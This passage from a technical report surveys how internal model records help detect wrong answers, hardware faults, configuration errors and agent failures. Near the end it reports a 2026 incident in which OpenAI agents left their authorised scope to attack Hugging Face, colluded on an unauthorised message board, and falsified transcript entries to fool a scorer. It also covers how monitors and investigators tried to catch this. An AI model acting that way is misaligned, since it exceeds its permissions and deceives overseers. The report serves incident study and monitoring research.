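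The probe was weakest on TruthfulQA answers that were fluent, confident and false, where its AUROC was between 0.50 and 0.57. These are the answers an operator would most want help with.

Carmichael's results also fit poorly with those of Li and colleagues. Llama-3.1-8B had almost no remaining signal in Carmichael's test, while Qwen2.5-7B had a clear one. In Li and colleagues' tests on multiple-choice questions, hidden states helped more with Llama than with Qwen. Li and colleagues used compressed, instruction-tuned versions, which might explain some of the difference. A simpler explanation is that predicting surprise in Wikipedia text is a different task from predicting wrong answers. Carmichael's paper is a preprint by one independent researcher, and its findings need to be replicated with answer correctness as the target.

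### High scores on answers the model did not write

Other papers report a much larger advantage for hidden states. *MULTIHALUDET* (Alvi, Sayeedi and Sayeedi, 2026) describes a detector with an AUROC of up to 0.986 on the HaluEval and TriviaQA question sets. Average token probability, average entropy and the model's judgement of its own answer scored between 0.41 and 0.50, no better than guessing.

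The detector, MultiHaluDet, passes a question and an answer through Mistral-7B or Llama-2-7B and summarizes the hidden states at 32 points from the first layer to the last. Each summary includes the state's size, its spread and the share of its values near zero. A small transformer processes the sequence of summaries, and six classifiers use its output to make the final prediction.

MultiHaluDet also uses the probabilities of the most likely next tokens and the entropy of the logits, so its score doesn't show how much the hidden states contribute on their own. Alvi and colleagues trained it on labeled examples, while the confidence measures it beat had no such training. The gap was narrower for one output-based method, which focuses on the important words in an answer and scored 0.71–0.81.

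The larger problem is that Mistral and Llama did not write the TriviaQA answers. Alvi and colleagues took the right answers from the answer key and the wrong ones from a small model, Gemma-2-2B. If the answer key has short names and Gemma tends to write phrases, a detector can score well by recognising Gemma's style. Alvi and colleagues did not train a detector on the text alone, which would have shown how well style predicts which answers are wrong.

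*PARALLAX* reports a check of this kind on six question datasets, four of which supply the model with prepared answers. The control compares the words of the false answer with those of the reference answer, without using a language model. It had an AUROC of 0.98 on HaluEval, one of the two datasets used for MultiHaluDet's results. A probe that also reaches 0.98 on HaluEval may therefore have detected only differences in wording.

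In a more direct test, the model wrote its own answers. DRIFT, a probe the same researchers built to track how hidden states change between layers, scored 0.96 on HaluEval's prepared answers but 0.62 on the model's own, which is only somewhat better than guessing.

Results on HaluEval also vary between laboratories. SAPLMA, the early correctness probe, scored 0.87–0.89 in tests by Alvi and colleagues but 0.54 in *PARALLAX*. *PARALLAX* used a much larger model, Llama-3.3-70B, and only 500 examples, so the two tests are not equivalent. Even so, knowing only the benchmark and the method gives little idea of what score to expect.

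Hidden states did better on HaluBench, where supervised probes scored 0.91 on Llama-3.3-70B and the average token logprob scored 0.56. A classifier trained on statistics of the logprobs, such as their average, minimum and variance, scored 0.76, so training the output-side detector reduced the probes' advantage from 0.35 to 0.15. The remaining 0.15 may include information that the logprob statistics miss, but the study did not combine the two detectors, so it did not measure how much hidden states add to the logprobs.

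Even that comparison is uncertain, because the text-only control scores 0.77 on HaluBench in the paper's results table but about 0.50 in one of its figures. If 0.77 is right, wording alone could explain a good part of the probes' performance.

### Recall and truth

Cheang, Chan and colleagues argue in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) that hidden states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something it learned, not whether the result is true. This may explain why hidden states help detect some errors and not others.

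Suppose a model answers "Chicago" when asked where Barack Obama was born. His name and the city often occur together in the training data, and the same association would correctly answer a question about where he lived before becoming president. Cheang and colleagues call this kind of error an associated hallucination. If the model knows nothing about a person called Brenda Johnston and says she was born in Portland, the answer isn't based on such an association, and they call it an unassociated hallucination. The wrong date in the treaty example, 1492, is probably an associated hallucination, since that year is strongly linked with Spain.

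Cheang and colleagues sorted wrong answers into these groups by blocking the model's attention to the name in the question and measuring how much the next-token probabilities changed. They used Jensen–Shannon divergence, as Belief-Trajectory Energy does. They classified an error as associated if the change was larger than the average for right answers. On 12,293 fill-in-the-blank questions, Llama-3-8B gave 3,506 right answers and made 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated errors.

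Existing detectors separated unassociated errors from right answers with an AUROC of about 0.86–0.93, but the range for associated errors was only 0.48–0.69. When trained to decline questions, the model learned to refuse 82% of those that led to unassociated errors but only 33% of those that led to associated ones.

A single AUROC can hide this weakness. Associated errors made up 16% of Llama's wrong answers. A detector that scored 0.60 on them and 0.90 on the rest would have an overall AUROC of 0.85, which seems good even though the detector would be nearly useless on associated errors.

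The mix of associated and unassociated errors depends on what people ask about. For the subjects with the fewest Wikipedia readers, almost all errors were unassociated. For the most popular subjects, 14% of all answers were associated errors and 34% were unassociated errors, so 29% of the errors were associated. A probe tested on obscure people will therefore tend to look better than it would on a service whose users mostly ask about famous ones.

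Part of the similarity between associated errors and right answers comes from the sorting method, which selects errors that rely on attention to the name. Cheang and colleagues therefore also disturbed the hidden states of the name and of the last token, neither of which they had used for sorting, and associated errors again behaved like right answers. The best detectors scored 0.69 on associated errors, so hidden states may still carry some information about truth. But the detection scores suggest that hidden states are least useful for catching mistakes in which the model confidently recalls the wrong thing.

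### Reading the text with a second model

Even if hidden states improve detection, the operator may not need to store those of the model that wrote the answer. *Grounding Probes* runs a second model on the text alone and uses that model's hidden states to detect unsupported answers. An investigator can run such a model months later, or use a better one developed since.

Anyone who has the text can run a second model on it and compute that model's hidden states, so those states count as output-side information. The original model's hidden states are worth storing for error detection only if they improve a detector that already uses the second model's. Li and colleagues compared the original model's hidden states with word counts and left stronger text representations to future work. Their gains of around 0.03 on multiple choice could shrink if the output-side detector included a capable second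 model.

MultiHaluDet's results also come from models reading answers they did not write. If its high scores turned out to reflect more than writing style, they would support saving the text for later analysis, but would not show that the writer's own hidden states were needed.

A second model can't judge whether an answer matches a source document if the log omits the document, and it may be wrong about the same facts as the model that wrote the answer. The first model's hidden states might also contain information about how it reached the answer that the text doesn't show, but an operator who can replay the run can recover those states without having stored them.

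### Small models and small samples

Most of these results come from open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Carmichael's largest model had 32 billion, and the largest in *PARALLAX* had 72 billion. None was among the most capable systems in use in 2026. As models improve, hidden states could add less, because stronger models may make fewer of the errors that leave a clear internal trace. They could also add more, because post-training can make token probabilities less informative.

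A developer can measure the conditional gain on its own model, but small gains take many labeled answers to detect. In the main multiple-choice test, Qwen's gain of 0.029 had a 95% confidence interval of 0.019 to 0.039, based on 1,750 questions, 318 of which the model got wrong. With 300 questions and the same error rate, the interval would be roughly 0.005 to 0.053. With 100 questions, it would include zero, so the developer could not tell whether the hidden states had helped.

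## Detecting faults and unfamiliar inputs

An operator can check whether a model ran correctly and whether its input was familiar without an answer key, by comparing the run's internal values with those from other runs. Internal records can therefore be better evidence on these two questions than on whether the model's answer is correct, although some of the checks catch only the most obvious faults.

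### Overflow and out-of-range values

The check that takes the least compute is to look for values that never occur in a fault-free run. Floating-point formats reserve special codes for infinity and for "not a number" (NaN), the result of an undefined operation such as infinity minus infinity. Any sum that includes a NaN is also NaN, so a single NaN soon spreads through the later layers.

In a September 2026 study of probes, Khatri stored the logits and the hidden states after blocks 3, 17, 26 and 34 of Gemma-3-4B at each recorded token position. Some of the model's activations exceed 65,504, the largest number float16 can represent. The block 3 states were finite, but the other four tensors stored at each position, including the logits, were NaN on every dataset and at every batch size.

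The software still chose tokens from the NaN logits, so the block-3 states for the generated text were finite numbers computed from meaningless tokens. An operator who recorded only an early layer could have missed the fault. The alarm also has to test for NaN explicitly, because every greater-than comparison with NaN is false. An alarm set to fire when a value exceeds 1,000 will not fire on a NaN.

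Operators can also record the norm (length) of the hidden state at each layer on healthy runs and flag values outside the usual range. This catches memory faults that change a value greatly but can miss small changes. In float16, flipping the highest exponent bit of 0.5 turns it into 32,768, which would be obvious in almost any norm, but flipping the last bit turns it into 0.5005, which looks like rounding. Meta (2025) describes a finer check that keeps a map of every neuron's typical outputs and looks for departures from it. Meta calls this check resource-intensive and suggests applying it to a sample of inference traffic.

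### Hardware that fails silently

Silent data corruption occurs when hardware computes a wrong result without reporting an error. Meta puts the rate at about one fault per thousand devices, compared with one per million for the bit flips that engineers had previously brought under control. If faults are independent, a server that divides a model among eight devices has a 0.8% chance of including a faulty one. These faults depend on the data being processed and on the device's temperature, voltage and age, so a chip can pass a test and fail later.

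*SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines 23 defective GPUs from a large training cluster and reports that the usual small test programs miss over 60% of defective devices. The paper's diagnosis system reruns the exact workload and data that triggered a failure, and it has handled 40 incidents at ByteDance. This evidence comes from training, but inference relies on the same kind of arithmetic, so rerunning stored requests would probably be a useful addition to an inference operator's hardware tests.

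A single fault usually does little harm to an answer. Huang, Di and Li (2026), in *Not All Errors Are Equal*, flipped one bit per run in three models of about 4 to 9 billion parameters. Averaged over the models, the largest drops in accuracy were from 83.7% to 79.5% on a multiple-choice task and from 42.4% to 37.4% on a task with longer answers. Later layers often corrected faults in earlier ones, so faults in the last three or four blocks did the most damage. Huang and colleagues suggest generating the first token twice and comparing the results. This would catch a temporary fault, but a defective chip might repeat its error, so the second computation should probably run on another device.

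More widespread damage can produce wrong answers that look like ordinary mistakes. In *Understanding LLM Hallucinations Caused by Soft Errors*, Wen, Ma and colleagues (2026) flipped random bits in models' weights and sorted the corrupted answers by type. Most were fluent but illogical at low error rates, while at high rates the models produced nonsense. On programming tasks, the shift to nonsense came at about one flipped bit in a billion, or 112 bits in a 7-billion-parameter model with two-byte weights. This rate is within the range Wen and colleagues cite for on-chip memory, but at least 100 times the rate they cite for error-corrected memory in data centres.

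Models also make logical errors on healthy hardware, so an illogical answer isn't evidence of a fault. The internal numbers can be ambiguous too. Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, found that corruption could cause NaNs and spikes in attention logits but could also resemble harmless numerical noise. Range checks can catch the NaNs and spikes, but finding a fault that resembles noise requires knowing how much noise is normal.

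### Comparing a run with a trusted reference

An exact replay requires the original hardware, software and batch size. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025), short for "divergence from reference", introduces a check that tolerates rounding differences. The main version, Token-DiFR, needs only the generated tokens and the settings.

It takes advantage of a common way to sample tokens. The server adds a random number gᵢ to each logit zᵢ and chooses the token with the highest total:

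sᵢ = zᵢ + T gᵢ

Here T is the temperature. If the random numbers come from a particular bell-like curve, the Gumbel distribution, each token wins with exactly its softmax probability. Anyone who knows the random seed can regenerate the same numbers. The check works as follows:

1. The operator saves the prompt, the generated tokens, the sampling settings and the seed.
2. A verifier runs a trusted copy of the model on the whole text in one pass, which gives the logits at every position.
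3. The verifier regenerates the random numbers and finds the token with the highest total at each position.
4. The score for each position is that highest total minus the total of the token the server actually produced. If the two tokens are the same, the score is zero.
5. The verifier caps extreme scores, averages the rest with them over many tokens, and compares the result with averages from runs known to be sound, including runs on other acceptable GPUs. A result well above those averages suggests a wrong configuration.

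In the treaty example, the logits for 1492, 1494 and 1529 are 9, 4 and 2. Suppose the random numbers are −0.8, 4.1 and 0.5, so the totals at temperature 1 are 8.2, 8.1 and 2.5. The trusted copy chooses 1492. If the server produced 1494, the score is 0.1, and rounding could explain the mismatch. If the server produced 1529, the score is 5.7, which is much harder to attribute to rounding.

One token is rarely enough to tell whether a run is sound, because over 98% of tokens matched between sound runs and over 95% often still matched when the server had a minor misconfiguration. Karvonen and colleagues tested three models, and Qwen3-30B-A3B was the hardest to check. The table shows how well Token-DiFR distinguished sound runs for that model from runs with weights compressed to four bits and from runs with a KV cache compressed to eight bits. The "strict" columns count only thresholds that flag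 fewer than 1% of sound batches, on a scale where 0.5 still means chance performance.

| Tokens averaged | 4-bit weights, AUROC | 4-bit weights, strict | 8-bit KV cache, AUROC | 8-bit KV cache, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.978 | 0.792 | 0.832 | 0.537 |
| 300 | 0.999 | 0.977 | 0.922 | 0.587 |
| 1,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.979 | 0.718 |
| 3,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.930 |
| 10,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

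The abstract's claim of an AUROC above 0.999 within 300 tokens uses the ordinary measure. The strict columns matter more to an operator who runs the check constantly and can't investigate many false alarms. When the fault-free runs came from several types of GPU, Token-DiFR could not reliably detect that this model was running at a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0, even with 10,000 tokens. It could do so within a few thousand tokens when the verifier's hardware and software matched the server's.

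A second version, Activation-DiFR, compares hidden states. The server multiplies each hidden state by a random matrix that compresses it to a few numbers. The verifier does the same with its own hidden state and measures the distance between the two results. The verifier could detect the 4-bit weights from two tokens with a strict score of 0.985, and the compressed KV cache from 16 tokens with a strict score of 0.998. On matching hardware, the compressed hidden states added less than half a byte per token on average. Activation-DiFR can't show that the server sampled the tokens properly, since the server could compute valid hidden states for any text.

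The ordinary AUROC for Activation-DiFR should be read with caution. It was about 0.85 for runs with the wrong random seed, although the seed does not affect hidden states computed from a given text. The strict score was 0.51, close to chance. Karvonen and colleagues explain that their classifiers can detect small differences between types of GPU, which probably accounts for the higher score.

A verifier also has to decide which differences are acceptable. When Karvonen and colleagues ran Qwen3-30B-A3B correctly in Hugging Face's software, its average Token-DiFR score was 0.06, slightly higher than the 0.05 for the 4-bit version. They left those runs out of their main results. They also checked five public services offering Llama-3.1-8B, and three differed from the reference more than the other two. At least two of the three were using an older chat template, which probably explains much of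 the difference. A mismatch therefore shows that the configuration differs from the reference, but the answers aren't necessarily worse.

Without the seed, the verifier can compute the average of −ln p for the recorded tokens, using the trusted copy's probabilities. Detecting some faults this way, such as compressed weights, takes roughly 5 to 10 times as many tokens as with Token-DiFR. A dishonest provider could also hide compressed weights by adjusting the temperature until the average looked normal. But this simpler measure detected the temperature error that Token-DiFR missed, so an operator has reason to use both.

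### Three faults at Anthropic

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three bugs that made Claude's answers worse in August and September 2025. The bugs overlapped in time and affected different models and platforms, so users' reports contradicted one another.

The first bug sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers that Anthropic had configured for an upcoming version, which accepted prompts of up to a million tokens. Starting on 5 August, it affected 0.8% of the model's requests. A routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic then raised the share to 16% in the worst hour of 31 August. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server. Some had many, because follow-up messages tended to go to the same server.

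On 25 August, Anthropic introduced a faulty setting on servers that use TPUs, Google's AI processors. The setting occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should have been very unlikely. Some users who wrote in English got replies containing Thai or Chinese characters, and some generated code had obvious syntax errors.

The remaining bug could remove the most likely token from the choices. The TPU software used an approximate search to find the most likely tokens quickly, and this search sometimes returned completely wrong results at certain batch sizes. A workaround from December 2024 had hidden the problem. In late August 2025, Anthropic corrected what it believed was the underlying cause, a mismatch between 16-bit and 32-bit arithmetic, and removed the workaround. The bug then appeared or disappeared depending on which operations ran before or after the search, and even on whether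 debugging tools were on, so adding hooks to investigate it could have made it disappear.

Anthropic had run benchmarks, safety evaluations and spot checks, and had released changes to small groups of users first. It says its evaluations were noisy and missed the problems users reported, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations they needed to reproduce the bugs. When complaints rose sharply on 29 August, the company did not immediately connect them with that day's traffic change.

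Anthropic does not say which internal records would have exposed the bugs, so these suggestions are inferences from its account. For the routing error, it would probably have been most useful to log the type of server that handled each request and compare it with the type that should have. A replay under the logged settings might have matched the original run perfectly and missed the error, because the servers may have computed correctly with the wrong configuration.

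The faulty TPU setting might not have shown up in the servers' own logprobs, because the error gave the wrong tokens high probabilities. A trusted copy of the model would have given a Thai word in an English sentence a very low probability, so a reference run could have revealed the fault. Counting characters from unexpected alphabets could also have revealed it, and Anthropic has since added tests for unexpected characters to its deployment process.

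To detect a fault that drops the most probable token, an operator could log the highest probability at each position, before any truncation, and whether the server selected that token. If the highest probability averages 0.8, a correct sampler at temperature 1 should select the top token about 80% of the time, or slightly more with top-p sampling. A lower share would point to a sampling fault, and a log of batch sizes could show when it occurred.

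### What fleet averages reveal and hide

Averaging logprobs over many answers can reveal a fault that is too small to detect in any single answer. Suppose tokens normally have an average logprob of −0.50 with a standard deviation of 1, and a misconfiguration lowers the average to −0.52. In an answer of 500 tokens, the average varies by chance by about 1/√500, or 0.045, which hides the drop of 0.02. Over a million tokens, the chance variation is only 0.001, so the drop is 20 times as large. A real service would need more tokens than this calculation suggests, because tokens in the same answer are not independent.

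An average over the whole fleet can also hide a serious fault in one part of it. If one server in 1,000 has an average of −1.00 instead of −0.50, the fleet's average falls by only 0.0005. The fault becomes clear when the operator calculates a separate average for each server. Many faults depend on hardware type, software version or batch size, so the operator should also group the records by these. But more comparisons produce more false alarms. If 1,000 healthy servers each have a normally distributed average, and the alarm fires on a drop of three standard errors, each round of checks will produce one or two false alarms on average.

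Rare faults can go unnoticed even in a single server's average. Karvonen and colleagues simulated a bug that made the sampler choose at random between the two most likely tokens at 1% of positions. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, the average Token-DiFR score could not distinguish these runs from fault-free ones. They then set every score below the 99.99th percentile of fault-free runs to zero, so only the most extreme tokens counted. With 10,000 tokens, this separated the two groups perfectly. But a one-time bit flip that corrupts a single answer may not show up in any average, and an operator would have to replay that request to find it.

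The average logprob can also change without a fault if customers start asking for different things. For example, text that counts upwards has higher token probabilities than a list of random numbers. Comparing servers that receive similar traffic removes much of this effect. Operators can also send the same test prompts to every server, although a fixed set will miss faults that only other inputs trigger. Replaying a random sample of real requests on a trusted server would catch some of those.

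### Measuring distance from tested inputs

A system can compute correctly on an input unlike anything its operator has tested. To detect such inputs, the operator runs the model on a reference set of tested inputs and saves a hidden state from the same layer and position for each. From these, the operator calculates the mean μ and the covariance matrix Σ, which describes how much each number varies and how the numbers vary together. The squared Mahalanobis distance of a new hidden state h is

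d² = (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)

This measures distance relative to the normal variation in each direction. Suppose a hidden state had only two numbers, with a mean of (10, 5), a variance of 1 each and a correlation of 0.8. The points (12, 7) and (12, 3) are both 2.8 units from the mean in ordinary distance. At (12, 7), both numbers are above average, as often happens in the reference data, and

d² = (2² + 2² − 2 × 0.8 × 2 × 2) / (1 − 0.8²) = 4.4

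At (12, 3), one number is high and the other is low, which is rare, and d² is 40. Checking each number separately would not distinguish the two cases, because each number is two standard deviations from its mean in both.

A real hidden state of 4,096 numbers has a covariance matrix with about 16.8 million entries, or 67 MB at four bytes each. The formula also requires more than 4,096 reference inputs, because otherwise Σ has no inverse. One solution is to measure distance only along the directions in which the reference data vary most. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025) includes this variant. The operator can then set the threshold using tested inputs left out of the calculation, for instance at the distance that 1% of them exceed.

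The result depends on how the operator combines the tokens' hidden states. A common method averages them all before measuring the distance, but *AP-OOD* (2026) points out that familiar and unfamiliar texts can have the same average. If one text's tokens all lie near 0 and another's lie at −10 and +10 in equal numbers, both average about 0. To detect failures in robots controlled by models that process images and language, *VLA-FAIL* (2026) measures the distance separately at each token position and keeps the largest.

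*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* also tests methods that don't use the Mahalanobis distance. One compares a new hidden state with its nearest neighbours in the reference set, and another counts sparse-autoencoder features that never appeared in that set. Nearest-neighbour methods may be more sensitive to rounding. When Khatri changed only the batch size in bfloat16, the sets of ten nearest neighbours at the last prompt token had an overlap of 0.95 (1 means no change). For sets of five and 50 neighbours, the overlap had dropped to between 0.43 and 0.51 by the 20th generated token, largely because the runs had produced different text.

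### Familiar errors and unfamiliar successes

A model can answer a question wrongly even when the distance is short. Llama-3-8B got nearly half of Cheang and colleagues' questions about the most popular subjects wrong, although those subjects probably appeared often in its training data. A new question can also resemble test questions that the model failed. If the reference set includes 1,000 questions about treaty dates and the model got 400 of them wrong, a new question about a treaty date is familiar, but the model still has a considerable chance of getting it wrong.

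A large distance doesn't mean the answer is wrong, either. Kossen and colleagues gave Llama-2-7B longer prompts that included the answer. These prompts would probably look unfamiliar compared with a reference set of plain trivia questions, yet the model answered them far better. The two experiments illustrate that familiarity and correctness are different, but neither measured distance in hidden states, so they don't show how often a distance score would mislead an operator. A change of language or layout could also increase the distance without making the question harder.

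An operator can check how distance relates to errors by grouping graded answers from live traffic by distance and comparing the groups' error rates. Even if the rates are the same, an input's distance from a probe's validation questions can help the operator judge whether the probe's measured accuracy applies to that input. The operator has to recompute the mean and covariance whenever the model changes.

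## Long agent runs and the investigation of incidents

An agent can take hundreds of actions in one run, and each action changes what the model reads next. A search result, an error message or the agent's own earlier mistake becomes part of the prompt. If an agent got each step right 99% of the time and could never correct a mistake, it would complete only about 60% of 50-step tasks correctly. Real agents correct some mistakes but base later steps on others.

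Token probabilities are harder to interpret in long agent runs because a model can copy an earlier mistake with high probability. Suppose an agent that pays invoices takes an outdated account number from an old email at step 3 and makes the transfer at step 9. By step 9 the number is already in the prompt, so the model copies it with a probability close to 1. The money goes to the wrong account even though every token of the transfer has a high probability. Any sign of uncertainty would have appeared at step 3, when the model chose which email to rely on.

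### Combining token scores into a score for the run

To score a whole run, an operator combines the token scores within each step, then combines the step scores. Every formula for doing this loses some information. If steps normally have an average entropy of 0.2 and one bad step in a run of 40 has 3.0, the mean over the run is only 0.27, so the bad step is easy to miss.

The maximum is 3.0, which reveals the bad step. But false alarms become more common as runs get longer, as they do for probes on long prompts. The maximum also doesn't show whether one step was bad or 30 were.

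An average over the last five steps would rise to 0.76 after the bad step and return to 0.2 five steps later, even if the agent was still acting on the mistake.

A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, can detect small changes that persist:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + zₜ − κ)

Here zₜ is how far the step's score lies above the healthy average, in standard deviations, and κ is an allowance for ordinary variation. With κ = 0.5, a run that stays one standard deviation above average adds 0.5 per step and reaches a threshold of 4 after eight steps. A run that stays 0.4 standard deviations above average never reaches the threshold.

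No formula can detect a failure from token scores that contain no sign of it. Park, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, tested this on robots, including with OpenVLA, a model that takes camera images and an instruction and generates a robot's movements as tokens. OpenVLA succeeded in 51% of its runs on a set of simulated tasks. The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failed runs a detector flags and the share of successful runs it does not flag. Guessing scores 0.5.

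| Detector | Tasks seen in training | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Highest token entropy | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| Average token entropy | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Hidden states, Mahalanobis distance | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Hidden states, nearest neighbours | 0.76 | 0.64 |

For this robot, token entropy was useless whether averaged or not, but hidden states contained some information about failure. This result may not apply to agents that write text and call tools, because movement tokens differ from words.

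Park and colleagues also address a labelling problem that any probe for agents will have. Operators usually know only whether a run failed, not when it began to fail. If they label every step of a failed run as a failure, they teach the probe to flag normal behaviour. The researchers instead trained a small network to compare the highest score in a failed run with the highest score in a successful one:

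loss = max(0, m − highest score in failed run + highest score in successful run)

With a margin m of 0.5 and highest scores of 0.6 and 0.3, the loss is 0.2, so training widens the gap. Another term pushes the scores in a failed run to be higher after their sharpest rise than before it. The resulting detector beat the strongest earlier classifier by up to 11.7 points of balanced accuracy, and its alarms came close to when people judged that the failure had begun.

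### Detecting agent failures without hidden states

*Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) is a larger study of software agents. It covers 2,823 runs in 25 datasets, with agents based on three small open models and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Many of the failures were planted, for instance by corrupting a tool's result. The paper is a single-author preprint, and it is inconsistent about how many runs used real tools, giving the number as 770 in one passage and describing all of the runs that way in another.

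The basic telemetry recorded 43 numbers for each step. Thirty-two represented the step's text, including tool results in later versions, four summarised token surprisal (−ln p), and seven covered the type of action, response time, output length and errors. Dubey later added eight numbers about behaviour, such as retries and drift from the task, and nine about the content of tool results, but none of the original or added numbers came from hidden states.

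The main monitor learned from healthy runs to predict the next step's telemetry. It kept a separate cumulative sum (CUSUM) of its prediction errors for text, surprisal and actions, and raised an alarm when any sum crossed a threshold. To allow false alarms on 5% of healthy runs, Dubey set the threshold at the level that the highest sum exceeded in 5% of healthy validation runs.

Of 1,002 runs with planted failures, the monitor caught 645, or 64%. A simpler monitor based on Mahalanobis distance caught 43%. The first monitor's lead was 40 percentage points when the run continued for at least nine steps after the failure began, but only 9 points when it ended within three steps. Depending on the dataset, the first monitor caught 48–100% of agents stuck in a loop but only 0–20% of those given the wrong document.

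The monitor performed much worse outside the conditions used for calibration. When Dubey calibrated it on a Qwen agent and applied it to a Llama agent doing the same tasks, it flagged 75% of healthy runs. On AFTraj-2K, a collection of agent runs built by other researchers, its AUROC was 0.745, but at the 5% setting it caught only 4.8% of failures, about as many as flagging 5% of runs at random would catch. Most of those failed runs ended within three steps, which left little time for evidence to accumulate.

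The monitor also did badly on 30 runs without planted failures, 11 of which failed. Its AUROC was between 0.31 and 0.42, worse than guessing. In seven of the 11, the agent had stopped without finishing. Five lines of code that checked for an empty or incomplete final step caught all seven.

Internal signals added almost nothing in this study. When Dubey removed the surprisal numbers from four datasets, the monitor's AUROC changed by 0.000 and its detection rate by 0.002. Tool results helped much more. Adding the nine content numbers raised detection of corrupted content from 28% to 59%.

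Checking an answer directly against the tool results worked better still. In one comparison, a program that recomputed the agent's stated total caught 60% of failures with no false alarms on 63 healthy runs, while the monitor caught 54% with 11 false alarms. Dubey had designed the checks after looking at those failures, so 120 later runs provide a fairer test. On those runs, recomputing totals caught 54% of failures, again with no false alarms. This kind of check works only when a program can recompute the task's answer.

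The internal signals in the test were only four summaries of token surprisal, so these results don't show that hidden states would be equally useless. Dubey accepts that someone with the model's weights could do better with hidden states, and cites work in which probes predicted an eventual failure from the first round.

### What investigators had after the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets and publishes software. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them communicated through an unauthorised message board, and about 700 joined the attack.

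OpenAI traced the Hugging Face break-in to its own agents through ordinary security logs. According to OpenAI's technical report, monitoring tools had raised alerts about related activity on 27 June and 5 July, but on-call staff advised after the June alert that the test didn't need to stop. Another alert came on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in. The next day, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials during its own response, which suggested that the companies were investigating the same incident.

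The main outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, and one from the safety organisation Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They worked from these records:

| Record | Contents | Known gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Message board | More than 70,000 messages and files | Agents also communicated through other channels |
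| Transcripts | About 1,300 runs, with the agents' written reasoning | Most lack some activity, and about 7% contain falsified tool results |
| Times | Approximate start and end of each run | The investigators had to reconstruct the time of each action |

They also interviewed nine OpenAI researchers. To check how complete the transcripts were, they took 100 random messages and looked for the action that had produced each one. From this they estimated that the transcripts covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

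The falsified results make it harder to use a transcript as evidence. Some agents found a way to make the transcript show one command while the computer ran another. OpenAI reports that no attempt it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately see. However, METR found clear evidence of false entries in at least 96 of the transcripts it received, although all those it noticed were small, obvious tests.

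The agents read the same false results that the transcript contains, so the transcript accurately records the model's input but not what the computer did. Replaying it would regenerate the right hidden states without exposing the falsification. To detect that, an operator would need a separate log of executed commands, stored where the agents can't reach it.

### What the records answered

The records were good enough to identify the agents and reconstruct the order of events. METR concluded that about 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol. The investigators could often trace a discovery from the agent that made it to those that copied it, because they could match messages with the transcripts of the agents that wrote and read them.

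The agents' written reasoning also gave evidence of their motives. Of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, 97 expressed interest in how the test would score their answers, and 89 in finding solutions or other agents' attempts. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." At least 20% of the agents showed interest in falsifying their transcripts. In the cases the investigators saw, they aimed to fool an automated scorer that they wrongly expected to read the transcripts.

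These counts are less certain than they look. The transcripts were too long for three people to read, so the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the analysis. The model made errors that they did not catch for some time, and it tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. It was also one of the two models involved in the attack, and METR could not rule out that it had presented a misleading picture.

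The investigators could not explain why a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July. They also could not rule out falsification too subtle to notice. OpenAI had deactivated the main model, so they could not test how it would act in other circumstances. The agreed scope excluded whether the agents would have done something more harmful and how the behaviour had arisen in training.

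OpenAI reviewed reasoning from earlier training runs and found that cheating had become more common during training, as had the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication between agents. It also found that training had rewarded some of this behaviour. The Decoder, a news site, reports that METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and have the most serious ones investigated, ideally by independent researchers, to identify the motives behind them and their causes in training.

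METR's data sources did not include hidden states. OpenAI describes its own reviews as covering the models' reasoning, actions and final outputs. By these accounts, text and ordinary system logs were enough to establish most of what happened.

### Written reasoning as a record

A model's written reasoning becomes part of its input and affects every later token. But much of the computation takes place in hidden states and never appears in that reasoning, so two agents could both write "I'll check the repository" and then search it for different reasons.

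An agent's written reasoning is better evidence of what the agent considered than of what it didn't. If an agent writes that an action is unauthorised and then takes it, that is good evidence that it had represented the restriction. If it never mentions the restriction, that is much weaker evidence that it hadn't represented it. METR's scans found little reasoning about hiding from people, but the investigators said they could not rule out stronger examples.

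Someone who can run the model can test whether a stated reason affected an action by removing the sentence that states it, regenerating what follows many times, and comparing how often the agent takes the action with and without that sentence. If the agent takes the action in 80% of runs either way, the sentence made no measurable difference. The reason might still have mattered, since other sentences or the task itself could lead the model to the same conclusion. METR's investigators could not run this test on the main model.

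Training can also make the record less useful. If a developer penalises reasoning that mentions cheating, a model may learn to keep cheating without mentioning it. METR notes that OpenAI tries to avoid training on written reasoning, which may help explain why the agents discussed their plans so openly.

OpenAI claims that the reasoning monitor it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The claim is plausible, given what the agents wrote. But OpenAI expanded the monitor after the incident, knowing what to look for. A better test would use new incidents and count how often the monitor alerts staff to harmless runs.

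### Turning hidden states into words

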